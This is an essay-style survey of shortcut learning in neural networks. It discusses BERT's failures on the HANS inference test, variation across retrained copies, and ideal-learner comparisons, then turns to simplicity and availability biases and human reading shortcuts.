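BERT scored 84 percent on the ordinary MNLI test. The other three networks in the study scored between 67 and 77 percent on it, but on the misleading pairs they mostly scored below 10 percent, and often close to zero. Guessing would have given 50 percent, since the only choice in HANS is whether or not the premise implies the hypothesis. A network that was merely confused by unfamiliar sentences should score near 50 percent. Scores far below that mean the networks were consistently applying the wrong rule.

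The sentences were not too hard for people. Three linguists got 97 percent right, and 95 crowd workers averaged 76 percent. The workers' average is below the 92 percent that people from the same population scored on MNLI, and it may overstate how well people in general would do, because the researchers excluded another 105 participants who failed simple control questions. But the workers were about equally accurate when the right answer was "entailment" (75 percent) and when it was not (77 percent). If they had been using the heuristics, nearly all their errors would have been on the non-entailment pairs, as the networks' were.

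### Data or architecture?

McCoy and colleagues attribute BERT's failure "in large part to insufficient signal from the MNLI training set", and don't conclude that BERT had not grasped how word order affects meaning. One of their reasons is that Yoav Goldberg had found BERT good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires at least telling a subject from an object. Yet BERT scored 0 percent on pairs that only swap the two, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". They argue that BERT probably had the grammatical information, but that nothing in MNLI made clear how to apply it to inference.

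That signal was weak. A network that always followed the lexical overlap heuristic would get 261 of the 392,702 training pairs wrong because of it, or about 0.07 percent. If the ordinary test has the same proportion of such pairs, six or seven of its 9,815 items are like this. The signal may be even weaker, because 133 of the 261 pairs have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" and "I care"). A network could get those right by learning another shortcut, that a missing "not" means contradiction.

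MNLI contains counterexamples to all three heuristics, so the intended rule scores slightly higher than they do, and a learner that gave each counterexample its full weight would have some reason to look for a better rule. But the difference in score is so small that the definition of underspecification clearly applies, since it requires only *about* the same performance.

Architecture also affected the results. SPINN, a network that receives each sentence together with its grammatical structure, got 6 percent of the misleading subsequence pairs and 11 percent of the misleading constituent pairs right, while the two simpler networks got at most 3 percent right after training on the same data. The improvement was modest, but McCoy and colleagues take it as a sign that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics and that SPINN's structure helped it use that evidence.

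### Adding the missing examples

If the training data caused these failures, better data should reduce them. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs to MNLI, built from the same 30 patterns as HANS but with different sentences, and retrained the four networks. BERT then scored 100 percent on every part of HANS. ESIM, an older network that reads sentences word by word, had scored 1 or 2 percent on the misleading pairs. After retraining, it scored 99 or 100 percent on every part. BERT's accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test rose from 84.1 to 84.4 percent.

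This last figure is strong evidence against a structural conflict. If BERT's best MNLI score had depended on the heuristics, the score should have fallen when BERT stopped using them, but it didn't. The result was different for the simplest network, DA, which ignores word order and so cannot distinguish "The doctor paid the actor" from "The actor paid the doctor." Its accuracy on misleading lexical overlap pairs rose only to 26 percent, and its MNLI score fell from 72.4 to 66.0. A network that cannot represent the intended rule may do best with the shortcut, so whether there is a conflict can depend on the network as well as the data.

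A perfect score on patterns that were in the training data could mean that BERT had just memorised them. To check this, the researchers repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the 30 patterns and testing the networks on those six. Some of what BERT learned carried over to the patterns it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy rose from 0 to 100 percent on subject-object swaps, and from 1 to 93 percent on sentences like "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor", paired with "The senator saw the actor".

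For other patterns, the added data replaced one shortcut with another. When the researchers left out passive examples labeled "entailment", such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" paired with "The tourists supported the authors", BERT's accuracy on them fell from 100 percent to 0. The added data still included passives where the hypothesis doesn't follow, and BERT had apparently learned to label any example with a passive premise "non-entailment". When the researchers instead left out the passives where the hypothesis doesn't follow, BERT labeled them all "entailment" and again scored 0. In both cases, every passive among the added examples had the same label.

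The rational-learner reading explains this result well, since the added passives fit both "passives mean no" and the real rule. But the result also gives the skeptic some support. An English speaker who knows what "supported by" means can work out who supported whom without seeing examples with both labels. If BERT had started the task with that knowledge in a usable form, the one-sided examples should not have misled it so completely.

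McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on another group's set of comparisons, in which one sentence says, roughly, that the cat is not nastier than the dog and the other swaps the animals. None of the 30 HANS patterns involve comparisons. Where the heuristic gives the wrong answer, the added training raised BERT's accuracy from 28 to 73 percent on short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 percent on long ones. So BERT had learned something more general than the HANS patterns, but was still far from learning the intended rule.

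### One hundred copies of BERT

All of these figures come from single training runs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), a follow-up study, showed how much that matters by training 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies had the same pretrained settings and training examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting values of the small final layer that turns BERT's output into a label.

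On the ordinary test, all the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and any two gave the same answer to 93 percent of the items on average. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent on subject-object swaps, and from 4 to 76 percent on sentence pairs like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager".

This is what an underspecified pipeline should produce. The examples, the architecture and the loss function were the same every time, so none of them can explain why one copy always fell for a swapped subject and object while another usually didn't. A structural conflict would have given every copy the same defect. (The range in ordinary scores, 1.2 points, is also many times larger than the 0.07 points at stake in the counterexamples to the lexical overlap heuristic.)

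The spread was smaller on some patterns, however. On misleading passives, the best of the 100 copies got only 4 percent right, and on several other patterns no copy got more than 5 percent right. The retraining had shown that BERT could answer these correctly without lowering its ordinary score. Most likely, the heuristic and the intended rule fit the training data almost equally well, and all the copies shared a bias toward the heuristic.

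No copy found the intended solution either. A score of 66 percent is not much better than guessing, and the best copy scored 55 percent on the misleading lexical overlap pairs as a whole. The copies differed in how strongly they relied on the heuristic, but the evidence that BERT could do without it comes from the retraining.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, later compared the ten copies that had done best on these pairs with the ten that had done worst. They joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another and measured the hybrid's accuracy on MNLI. The early layers were interchangeable. When the join was more than about three quarters of the way up the network, hybrids of a good copy and a bad one lost a lot of accuracy, while hybrids of two copies from the same group lost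 almost none. The two groups therefore seem to have extracted much the same information from a sentence but used it differently in their last layers. That fits the suggestion that BERT had the grammatical information but did not reliably use it, though interchangeable layers are only indirect evidence of what those layers contain.

### Was the choice rational?

The 100 copies support one half of the rational-learner reading, that the training data did not determine how a network should treat a swapped subject and object. It seems unfair to fault a network for not learning something its training data gave so little evidence for.

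These results count against the other half of the claim, that the network adopted the shortcut because it was the sensible response to the evidence. All 100 copies had the same evidence but learned different rules. Their training differed only in the order of the examples and some random starting values, neither of which is evidence about English. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training has many equally attractive end points and call the choice among them "essentially arbitrary".

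A defender of the rational-learner reading could reply that choosing arbitrarily between equally good rules is no mistake, but this argument works better for actions than for beliefs. A traveller who has to take one of two equally good roads can reasonably toss a coin. Someone who knows that the evidence fits two rules equally well, however, should be unsure which one is true and give an uncertain answer when the rules disagree. The copy that got every subject-object swap wrong predicted "entailment" every time rather than giving uncertain answers.

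Averaging the predictions of many separately trained networks comes closer to what an ideal learner would do. D'Amour and colleagues mention that engineers already do this to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs. So if the response to MNLI was rational at all, the rationality may belong to the whole collection of possible training runs rather than to any one network.

As a group, the copies strongly favored the heuristic. They averaged 19 percent accuracy on subject-object swaps, although MNLI contained examples against the heuristic as well as for it. Whether that preference was justified depends on how far an ideal learner would have relied on the heuristic, which has to be calculated.

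A skeptic needs evidence from many runs to draw conclusions about a training method. The first HANS study reported 0 percent on subject-object swaps for one trained copy of BERT, but another run of the same method might have scored 40 or 60 percent. The passives give the skeptic much stronger evidence, because all the runs failed on them.

### HANS and newer models

These experiments are old, but BERT still behaves the same way. In *UNMASK* (2026), a version of BERT trained on MNLI scored 84.6 percent on the ordinary test and 9.5 percent (standard deviation 9.8 points) on sentence pairs with misleading lexical overlap.

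Larger language models can attempt the task from an instruction, without training on MNLI. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested several of these models on samples from HANS. The table gives the models' accuracy on the misleading pairs.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
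| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.8% | 58.3% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

GPT-4 also got about 96 percent of the other pairs right, so it didn't do well in this table simply by answering "no" to everything. It had largely overcome the heuristic that misled BERT about who paid whom, but it still made a fair number of mistakes on the other two heuristics. The Llama model's scores were similar to BERT's. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) found that the later GPT-4o scored 82 percent on HANS as a whole, between the crowd workers' 76 and the linguists' 97. BERT scored 52 percent in the same study and answered "entailment" to almost everything.

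These models might have seen HANS during training, since it has been public since 2019. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) checked two models they had trained themselves and found almost no trace of HANS in the training text. They also found that the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with 405 billion parameters, did better on HANS than the smaller ones. All the Llama models did rather badly without examples in the prompt and much better with a few. Small models can still fail completely. Google's Gemma 3 1B scored about 52 percent in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

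Madaan and colleagues note that companies rarely report inference tests of this kind when they release a large model. Published HANS scores are mostly for systems from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how the much stronger models of late 2026 would score. Even a good HANS score would not prove that a model is free of shortcuts. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) reports that three large models did much worse on items that combined several misleading cues than on HANS.

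MNLI itself still permits shortcuts. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested models on MNLI sentences with all the nouns deleted, which should make many of the questions unanswerable. GPT-4o kept 56 percent of its advantage over guessing, and the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49 percent. On a harder test built from items that had fooled earlier models, each kept only about a quarter. Neither model had been specially trained on MNLI, so they seem to have kept their advantage there largely because the remaining words in many of the questions give away the answer.

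Newer models can also fail in this way. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. Both scored 92 to 93 percent on the ordinary test, well above BERT's 84. On HANS, they got more than 99 percent of the pairs right when the heuristics gave the correct answer, but only 39 and 45 percent when the heuristics gave the wrong one. Both models were pretrained on far more text than BERT, but they still labeled more than half of these misleading pairs "entailment".

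## How far would an ideal learner rely on a shortcut, and do networks go further?

McCoy and colleagues trained a hundred copies of BERT, all of which tended to use the word-overlap heuristic. Whether they relied on it too much depends on how much reliance the training data justified. We can judge this by comparing them with an ideal learner, which weighs each feature exactly by the evidence it carries about the label.

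### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a learner has to distinguish photographs of cows and camels, and the two are equally common. The core feature is the animal's shape, and the shortcut is the ground, which is usually grass for cows and sand for camels. If shape indicates the right animal 90 percent of the time, a cow-like shape is nine times as likely in a photograph of a cow as in one of a camel, so it gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "cow". If the ground is right 95 percent of the time, grass gives odds of 19 to 1.

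Suppose also that the two features are independent given the label. This means that among photographs of cows, those with a misleading shape are no more likely than the others to have misleading ground. By Bayes' rule, the learner should then multiply the odds or, equivalently, add their logarithms. If shape is right with probability *p* and the ground with probability *q*:

log-odds of "cow" = ± ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ± ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))

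Each term is positive if its feature indicates "cow" and negative if it indicates "camel". The learner answers "cow" when the sum is above zero.

This is also the target of ordinary training. Cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability a network gives the correct label. *Complexity Matters* (2024) proves that a network with access only to the shortcut feature would minimise this loss by outputting exactly that feature's log-odds.

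If shape is right 90 percent of the time and the ground is right 95 percent, the two terms are 2.20 and 2.94. The ideal learner therefore follows the ground whenever the features conflict, and scores 95 percent. If someone then pairs animals with backgrounds at random, its score falls to 50 percent. The learner could avoid this drop only by relying on shape, which would have lowered its score on the original photographs to 90 percent.

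If shape is right 99 percent of the time, its term rises to 4.60. The ideal learner then follows shape whenever it conflicts with the background, and scores 99 percent whether or not the backgrounds are random.

If both features are always right, both terms are infinite and the formula is undefined, but a learner can still estimate each feature's reliability by counting examples. Shape and location were both right in all 4,000 images of the star-and-moon training set. A learner with no initial opinion about either feature's reliability would therefore estimate odds of 4,001 to 1 for each. When the features conflict, these odds cancel exactly, so only a prior preference for one feature could break the tie.

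| Core feature right | Shortcut feature right | In a conflict, the ideal learner | Score in-distribution | Score with the shortcut feature randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | follows the shortcut feature, 68% confident | 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 95% | follows the core feature, 84% confident | 99% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | is undecided without a prior preference | 100% | 75% if it guesses in conflicts |

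An ideal learner would therefore fall to chance when the shortcut feature is more reliable than the core feature, but never when the core feature is more reliable. To tell whether a network learned badly, we need to know both its out-of-distribution score and how reliable each feature was in training.

In the first row, the ideal learner's answers ignore shape completely, but shape still affects its confidence, which is 99.4 percent when shape and ground agree and 68 percent when they don't. A network that is equally confident in both situations is not behaving like an ideal learner, even if it gives all the same answers.

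The assumption of independence matters too. Two independent shortcut features that are each right 90 percent of the time have a combined log-odds of 4.39, which outweighs the 3.89 of a core feature that is right 98 percent of the time. But if the second shortcut is a copy of the first, it adds no evidence. A field of grass fills thousands of pixels that mostly repeat the same evidence, so a learner that counted each patch separately would rely on grass far too much.

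A rough estimate is possible for BERT. The counts for the lexical overlap heuristic in MNLI (2,158 to 261) give odds of 8.3 to 1 for "entailment". People agreed with 92 percent of MNLI's labels, so the intended rule might give odds of about 11.5 to 1 for its answer. On a sentence pair that swaps subject and object, an ideal learner that could use both would choose "non-entailment" with only 58 percent confidence. The hundred copies of BERT chose it 19 percent of the time on average, which suggests that they relied on the heuristic too much. The estimate is fragile because it treats overlap and meaning as independent, which they hardly are, and because the conclusion would reverse if the intended rule matched fewer than 89 percent of the labels. Firmer conclusions need data in which researchers know how reliable each feature is.

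### Signals that people cannot see

This calculation doesn't depend on whether a person would notice a feature. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that what networks learn doesn't depend on it either. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Many researchers had attributed such errors to noise or to quirks of high-dimensional data.

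To test another explanation, Ilyas and colleagues took the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and picked a new class at random for each one. They altered each image just enough for an existing network to assign it to the new class, then labeled it with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks full of mistakes, such as an ordinary dog labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled photographs.

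The network that had seen only the "mislabelled" images scored 63.3 percent, compared with 95.3 percent for a network with normal training and 10 percent for guessing. It had learned about cats almost entirely from invisible patterns in pictures of other things, and those patterns also occur in real photographs of cats. On a set of larger photographs, the score was 87.9 percent, compared with 96.6 percent after normal training.

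In a second version, every image in a class received the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled "cat". Visible shape then predicted the training labels too, but a network that relied on it would get every test photograph wrong. The new network still scored 43.7 percent, so it had used the invisible patterns for a large share of its answers even though shape was available. This version also deals with the objection that some visible information may have leaked into the random labels (Gabriel Goh found a small amount), because a leak here would have lowered the score.

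These patterns count as shortcut features because they work on ordinary photographs and fail after a change that leaves the animal's shape intact. But they are predictive beyond a single training set. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that classifiers tend to use "any available signal", and in their formal model usefulness is the only thing that distinguishes features during training. A network like that would come close to the ideal learner. Their experiments support the weaker claim that the signals exist and networks use them, but didn't test whether networks give each signal the right weight. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit such patterns, so the explanation doesn't cover every case.

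The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, points out that a pattern can predict well without being a property of the thing in the picture. The pattern might be an *artefact*, which the processing of the input helps to create. For example, a lens flare reliably indicates where the light sources in a scene are, but much of its appearance comes from the lens. Buckner also describes a visual migraine reliably triggered by sunlight flickering through the trees in a forest on a cycling route. The migraine was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

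Buckner leaves open whether the invisible patterns are artefacts. They may be real, like the contrasts that some birds, which have an extra type of colour receptor, can see in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. To find out, he suggests identifying which design choices produce a pattern, checking whether very different methods find it too, and testing whether intervening on it changes anything else. Ilyas and colleagues have some evidence that different networks find the same patterns, since networks with several architectures learned from images the researchers had altered to fool just one. But those networks had a lot in common, so they could share artefacts.

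An ideal learner in the sense used here would use an artefact as readily as any other feature that predicted the label equally well. Buckner's distinction therefore doesn't make the networks' choice irrational, but it does show that a learner can weigh its evidence perfectly and still track something about its own equipment.

### Predictivity and availability

A learner that chose features only for their usefulness would not rely more on a feature that became easier to extract but no more reliable. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues tested whether networks behave this way by separating how reliably a feature predicts the label (its predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it (its availability).

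Each of their artificial examples starts as two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each number comes from a bell curve centred above zero for one class and below zero for the other, so its sign indicates the class. The distance between the centres sets the feature's predictivity, which was 90 percent for the core feature and at most that for the shortcut. To turn each pair into a list of 100 numbers, the researchers assigned each feature a random direction in 100-dimensional space, multiplied the direction by the feature's value and by a scale factor, and added the two results. A larger scale factor makes a feature more available without adding information, just as recording a length in millimetres instead of metres makes the number a thousand times larger.

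Linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from the 1930s, finds the ideal classifier for this kind of data. The two features were correlated within each class, so part of the shortcut's evidence only repeated the core feature's, and the ideal classifier discounts that part. When the shortcut feature is right 85 percent of the time, the ideal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut feature.

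Hermann and colleagues compared a trained network with this ideal by having both classify a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. For each, they measured how much more closely its answers followed a shortcut-only rule than a core-only rule. The network's *shortcut bias* is its score minus the ideal classifier's, so a positive bias means that the network relied on the shortcut more than the evidence warranted.

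When the two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut feature was available enough, they favoured it even though it was less predictive, and in one example the bias reached 0.53 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Purely linear networks had little, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Passing the core feature through several layers of random transformations, which made it harder to recover, also increased the bias.

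The researchers fitted the linear method to the same inputs that they gave the networks, 3,200 examples at a time. This simple method found the right weighting, so a lack of evidence in the data can't explain why the networks didn't.

Hermann and colleagues also analyze the bias mathematically. A very wide network behaves approximately like kernel regression, a method that predicts a label from how similar a new input is to each training input. The formula for similarity, called the kernel, depends on the network's architecture. They prove that availability has no effect on which feature influences the predictions more when the kernel is that of a linear network. With the kernel of a network of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, the more available of two equally predictive features always has more influence. When predictivity differs, the feature with the larger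 product of scale and class separation has more influence, so a large enough scale can make up for lower predictivity. The proof uses an approximation of the kernel and assumes very little variation within each class. It establishes the direction of the bias but provides little information about its size.

Availability also matters in images. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and the network ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when it was larger, even if its colour was less predictive. They then used Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird predicted the label 99 percent of the time, and the researchers varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18's accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell sharply, while an ideal classifier's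 changed far less. This resembles the second row of the table, in which an ideal learner follows the core feature and loses nothing.

The Waterbirds comparison may be unfair to the network, because only a learner that can already recognise the birds can count on a feature that is right 99 percent of the time. This network started from random settings and had 1,200 training photographs, so it also had to learn what a waterbird looks like. If what it had learned about the birds was right only 80 percent of the time, relying on a 95 percent reliable background was sensible. Enlarging the birds or removing colour from the backgrounds did make networks rely more on the bird at the same predictivity, but those changes might also have made birds easier to learn. The artificial data are better evidence that networks rely on shortcuts more than an ideal learner would, because the linear method had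 to learn from the same examples as the network.

### When the better feature loses

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a dataset that fits the second row of the table even more clearly. Each example has one simple feature and 49 complex ones. A single cut-off on the simple feature gives the right label 95 percent of the time. Each complex feature always predicts the label correctly, but its values fall into seven bands that alternate between the classes, so using it takes six cut-offs.

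An ideal learner would score 100 percent and lose no accuracy when the simple feature was randomised. The networks scored about 95 percent, and randomising the simple feature reduced their accuracy to 50 percent. They could learn the complex features, because they reached 100 percent when the researchers removed the simple feature from the training data. The simple feature lowered their accuracy even on the in-distribution test, so using the complex features instead would have improved both in-distribution accuracy and robustness.

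The networks were also too confident. In a related dataset where every feature predicted the label perfectly, randomising all the complex features left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged. An ideal learner would have become less confident when dozens of perfectly reliable features conflicted with the simple one it was following, unless it had been almost certain from the start that only the simple feature mattered.

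Shah and colleagues also tried averaging independently trained networks, but the ensemble still relied only on the simplest feature because all its members had the same bias.

The main limitation is that these features are artificial, and few real tasks offer a choice between one cut-off and six. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had shown such extreme bias on semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a "feature".

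The effect also occurs in a linear model when the core and shortcut features are equally simple, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. The core feature always predicts the label correctly, while the shortcut does so 90 percent of the time but has values ten times as large. The other 298 numbers in each input are noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly, but it scored below 40 percent on a test in which the shortcut was wrong 90 percent of the time.

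Puli and colleagues trace this to the loss function. Cross-entropy keeps falling as a model becomes more confident, so training keeps changing the weights. This moves a linear model towards the *max-margin* solution, which classifies every training example with at least a fixed margin while keeping the weights as small as possible. Because the shortcut feature's values are ten times larger, a weight of 0.1 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the core feature. Using the shortcut feature alone would misclassify the 100 or so exceptions, but the model can fit those by memorising their noise. They prove that under certain conditions this combination needs smaller weights than relying mainly on the core feature.

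Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models, but they trained with squared error rather than cross-entropy, and their inputs had no separate noise to memorise. So whether a linear model relies too heavily on a shortcut seems to depend on the loss function and the rest of the input.

Puli and colleagues then changed the loss function to penalize excessive confidence, which encourages a model to be equally confident about all examples. With the same kind of data, a neural network that had done worse than chance now scored 100 percent. On the Waterbirds photographs, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 70.8 percent to between 75.9 and 80.5 percent, depending on the version of the loss. This gain was much smaller, but in both cases the extra reliance on the shortcut came at least partly from the learner.

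Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that large margins can't be the only cause. (The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, describes how a very wide network learns.) They study linear networks on data in which most examples fall into clusters that share the shortcut feature. The network fits the patterns of the largest clusters first, and those patterns keep the most influence after training, even with a strong penalty on large margins. This influence depends on variation within the clusters, which Hermann and colleagues assumed to be very small in their proof.

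This explains why shortcuts appear, but it doesn't show that networks rely on them too much. The formula Lim and colleagues derive for the trained network describes the linear function with the lowest squared error on the data, which is what a learner limited to linear functions should learn. As they put it, "the shortcut bias arises from learning the label itself".

They also measured availability on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. A pretrained ResNet-18 was better adapted to learning a "shortcut" labelling of the images than the true one. But they had chosen the shortcut labelling based on the network's predictions, so this result isn't surprising.

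### Is a preference for easy features a sensible prior?

A defender of the rational-learner reading can reply that the ideal learner in the table treated all rules as equally likely before seeing the data, while a sensible learner might expect simple rules to be right more often.

Such a prior has a good justification. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains, at most 2^*k* rules have a description of *k* bits or fewer. There are therefore at most 1,024 rules of up to 10 bits, and the chance that a given rule matches 20 coin tosses is about one in a million. So if a 10-bit rule fits 20 labels, the fit is very unlikely to be a coincidence. This conclusion doesn't hold for a rule that takes a million bits to describe.

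*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a prediction about shortcuts. Its idealised learner chooses the rule that minimises the total bits needed to describe the rule and, given the rule, the training labels. Describing a given rule takes a fixed number of bits, while describing the labels takes more with each example. A complex rule that predicts better should therefore replace a simple one once there is enough data.

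Encoding each label takes 0.286 bits with a shortcut that is right 95 percent of the time and 0.081 bits with a core rule that is right 99 percent of the time. If the core rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, its saving of 0.206 bits per example makes up for that after about 4,900 examples. With fewer examples, relying on the shortcut is the right choice for this learner, even though the core feature is more reliable. If the two rules fit equally well, as in the star-and-moon images, the longer rule saves nothing per example, so no amount of data makes it worthwhile.

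This makes Shah and colleagues' result look less damning. When they removed the simple feature, the alternative to a complex rule was guessing, so the complex rule saved a full bit per label. With the simple feature present, it saves only 0.286 bits per label, so a learner with a simplicity prior would need about three and a half times as many examples to adopt it. Networks could learn the complex features when the simple one was absent, but that doesn't prove they had enough data to prefer those features when it was present.

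In a harder test, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies strings of random bits whose label depends on whether two particular bits differ. This core rule is always right, but neither bit alone helps predict the label. A third bit, the shortcut, usually matches the label. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that when exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, a two-layer network gets almost every exception wrong, even with enough examples to learn the core rule if the shortcut were absent.

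The core rule isn't much longer than the shortcut. In strings of 100 bits, it takes about 12 bits to name a pair of positions and 7 to name a single one. Suppose describing the comparison takes another 100 bits. If the shortcut is wrong 10 percent of the time, the core rule saves 0.47 bits per example, so it should give the shorter total description after about 225 examples. In a simulation with these settings, the network processed 5,000 examples at every update, and the shortcut still suppressed the core feature. A preference for short rules can't explain this. The network seems to have relied on the feature its training method could learn fastest, which need not be the simplest.

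The effects of scale are even harder to justify. In Hermann and colleagues' main experiments and in Puli and colleagues' linear task, both features were equally simple, and the models favoured the one with larger values. That preference makes little sense as a general policy, since recording one measurement in millimetres instead of metres would change which feature the learner relies on. One could defend it for photographs, because labels often name something large in the picture.

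One can also defend almost any bias by choosing a suitable prior afterwards. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models a network's choice between memorising and generalising as a Bayesian trade-off between loss and complexity, and the model matches many of the observed transitions. But the model needs a weaker penalty on complexity to match wider networks. A network's width is not evidence about the task, so at least part of this "prior" reflects how the network is built. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) describes the more traditional view in cognitive science that ordinary networks have no prior that one could analyse as rational.

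Buckner recalls the philosopher W. V. Quine's answer to the puzzle about "green" and "grue". Quine suggested that people find some similarities natural because noticing them helped their ancestors survive. That history gives some reason to trust such a prior. A preference for features with large values has no comparable record of success on the tasks people give to networks, although the developers' choice of architectures that worked well in the past may be a weak substitute.

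### Does the excess shrink with more data?

A prior should lose its influence as evidence accumulates, so excess reliance on a shortcut that comes from a sensible prior should disappear with enough data, and some of it does. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on coloured digits moved from using colour to using shape as the training set grew, in the same order as their idealised learner. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if exceptions remain a constant share of the data, the network eventually learns the core rule too, but doesn't forget the shortcut.

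Training longer on the same examples is not a substitute for adding more. Puli and colleagues' linear model still did worse than chance after 50,000 passes through its 1,000 examples. More examples might well have helped, because the researchers' proof requires exceptions to the shortcut to be few compared with the number of dimensions available for memorising them. With 300 dimensions, a growing dataset would soon break that condition. Breaking it could take far more data for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have about 150,000 dimensions.

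The shortcut may remain even if the excess reliance on it disappears. When the shortcut feature adds evidence that the core feature lacks, more data only makes the ideal learner more confident in it. Marty and colleagues predict that a large enough dataset can even create new shortcuts. Learning to recognise where each image came from becomes worthwhile only with many examples, and the learner then starts to use the source to predict the label. The pneumonia network that identified hospitals did something similar, and in this case the ideal learner would also fail at a new hospital.

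### A biased learner or missing understanding?

Networks' excess reliance on shortcuts is a problem for the rational-learner reading. In experiments by Hermann, Shah, Puli and their colleagues, networks relied on the shortcut even though the data favoured the core feature. A simplicity prior explains some of this reliance, but not the effects of scale or the bit-string results.

Excess reliance on a shortcut doesn't prove the skeptical reading right. Linear discriminant analysis had no shortcut bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, because it was the standard for measuring that bias, but nobody would say that it understood anything. Puli and colleagues removed a linear model's excess reliance on a shortcut by changing its loss function, and it would be strange to say that this gave the model understanding. A model can weigh two features correctly without understanding anything, so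 a failure to do so can have causes unrelated to understanding.

The skeptic can still draw a narrower conclusion about particular trained networks. Someone who understood Shah and colleagues' task would have had a reason to use the complex features, since they would have raised the score from 95 to 100 percent. The networks' outputs showed no sign of those features, so the networks were not using them. This is stronger evidence of missing understanding than accuracy falling to chance when the shortcut was the best available guide, because a learner that knew exactly how both features worked would have given the same answers in that case.

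## Do people take shortcuts too, and does that help the networks' case?

People don't meet the standard of an ideal learner either. They skim, guess from context and rely on rules of thumb, yet nobody concludes that they understand nothing. Defenders of neural networks can therefore reply that networks only do what people do. This reply works only if people take shortcuts in the same sense as networks, and understand the task while they do so.

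### Rats and students

Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by slight differences in the colour of its walls, even though a rat's retina supports only crude colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to distinguish the colours disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. The story comes from a personal communication in the early 1990s, so it is more an illustration than evidence. The rats made no mistake, since smell got them through the maze and only the experimenters cared about colour, but anyone who credited them with good colour vision would have been wrong.

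Animals also overlook good cues. In the "blocking effect", once an animal has learned that a flash of light predicts food, it sometimes fails to learn a second cue that predicts food equally well. Shah and colleagues' networks similarly ignored dozens of perfectly predictive features because a simple one was enough.

The same article's human example is a history exam. Alice has spent weeks absorbed in Hannibal's campaigns, while Bob memorized the textbook the night before. The exam includes a question about how many elephants Hannibal had, and Bob does better. Educational researchers call Bob's approach surface learning. It works well on multiple-choice tests but tends to fail on essay questions. Bob has little reason to change it while his grades are good.

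Bob responded sensibly to the exam, but he doesn't understand Roman history, and his teacher would see that after asking him one question that wasn't in the book. If a network that takes shortcuts is like Bob, the comparison supports the skeptic. The comparison helps the network's case only if the person understands the subject and takes the shortcut anyway.

### Misreading a sentence one understands

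Research on reading has found people who take shortcuts. In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) gave people sentences such as "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib". Readers at first think Anna is dressing the baby. When they reach "played", they have to revise, because the baby is the one playing and Anna must be dressing herself. Most readers correctly said afterwards that the baby played in the crib. But many also said that Anna dressed the baby, so they had kept part of their first interpretation even though the rest of the sentence ruled it out.

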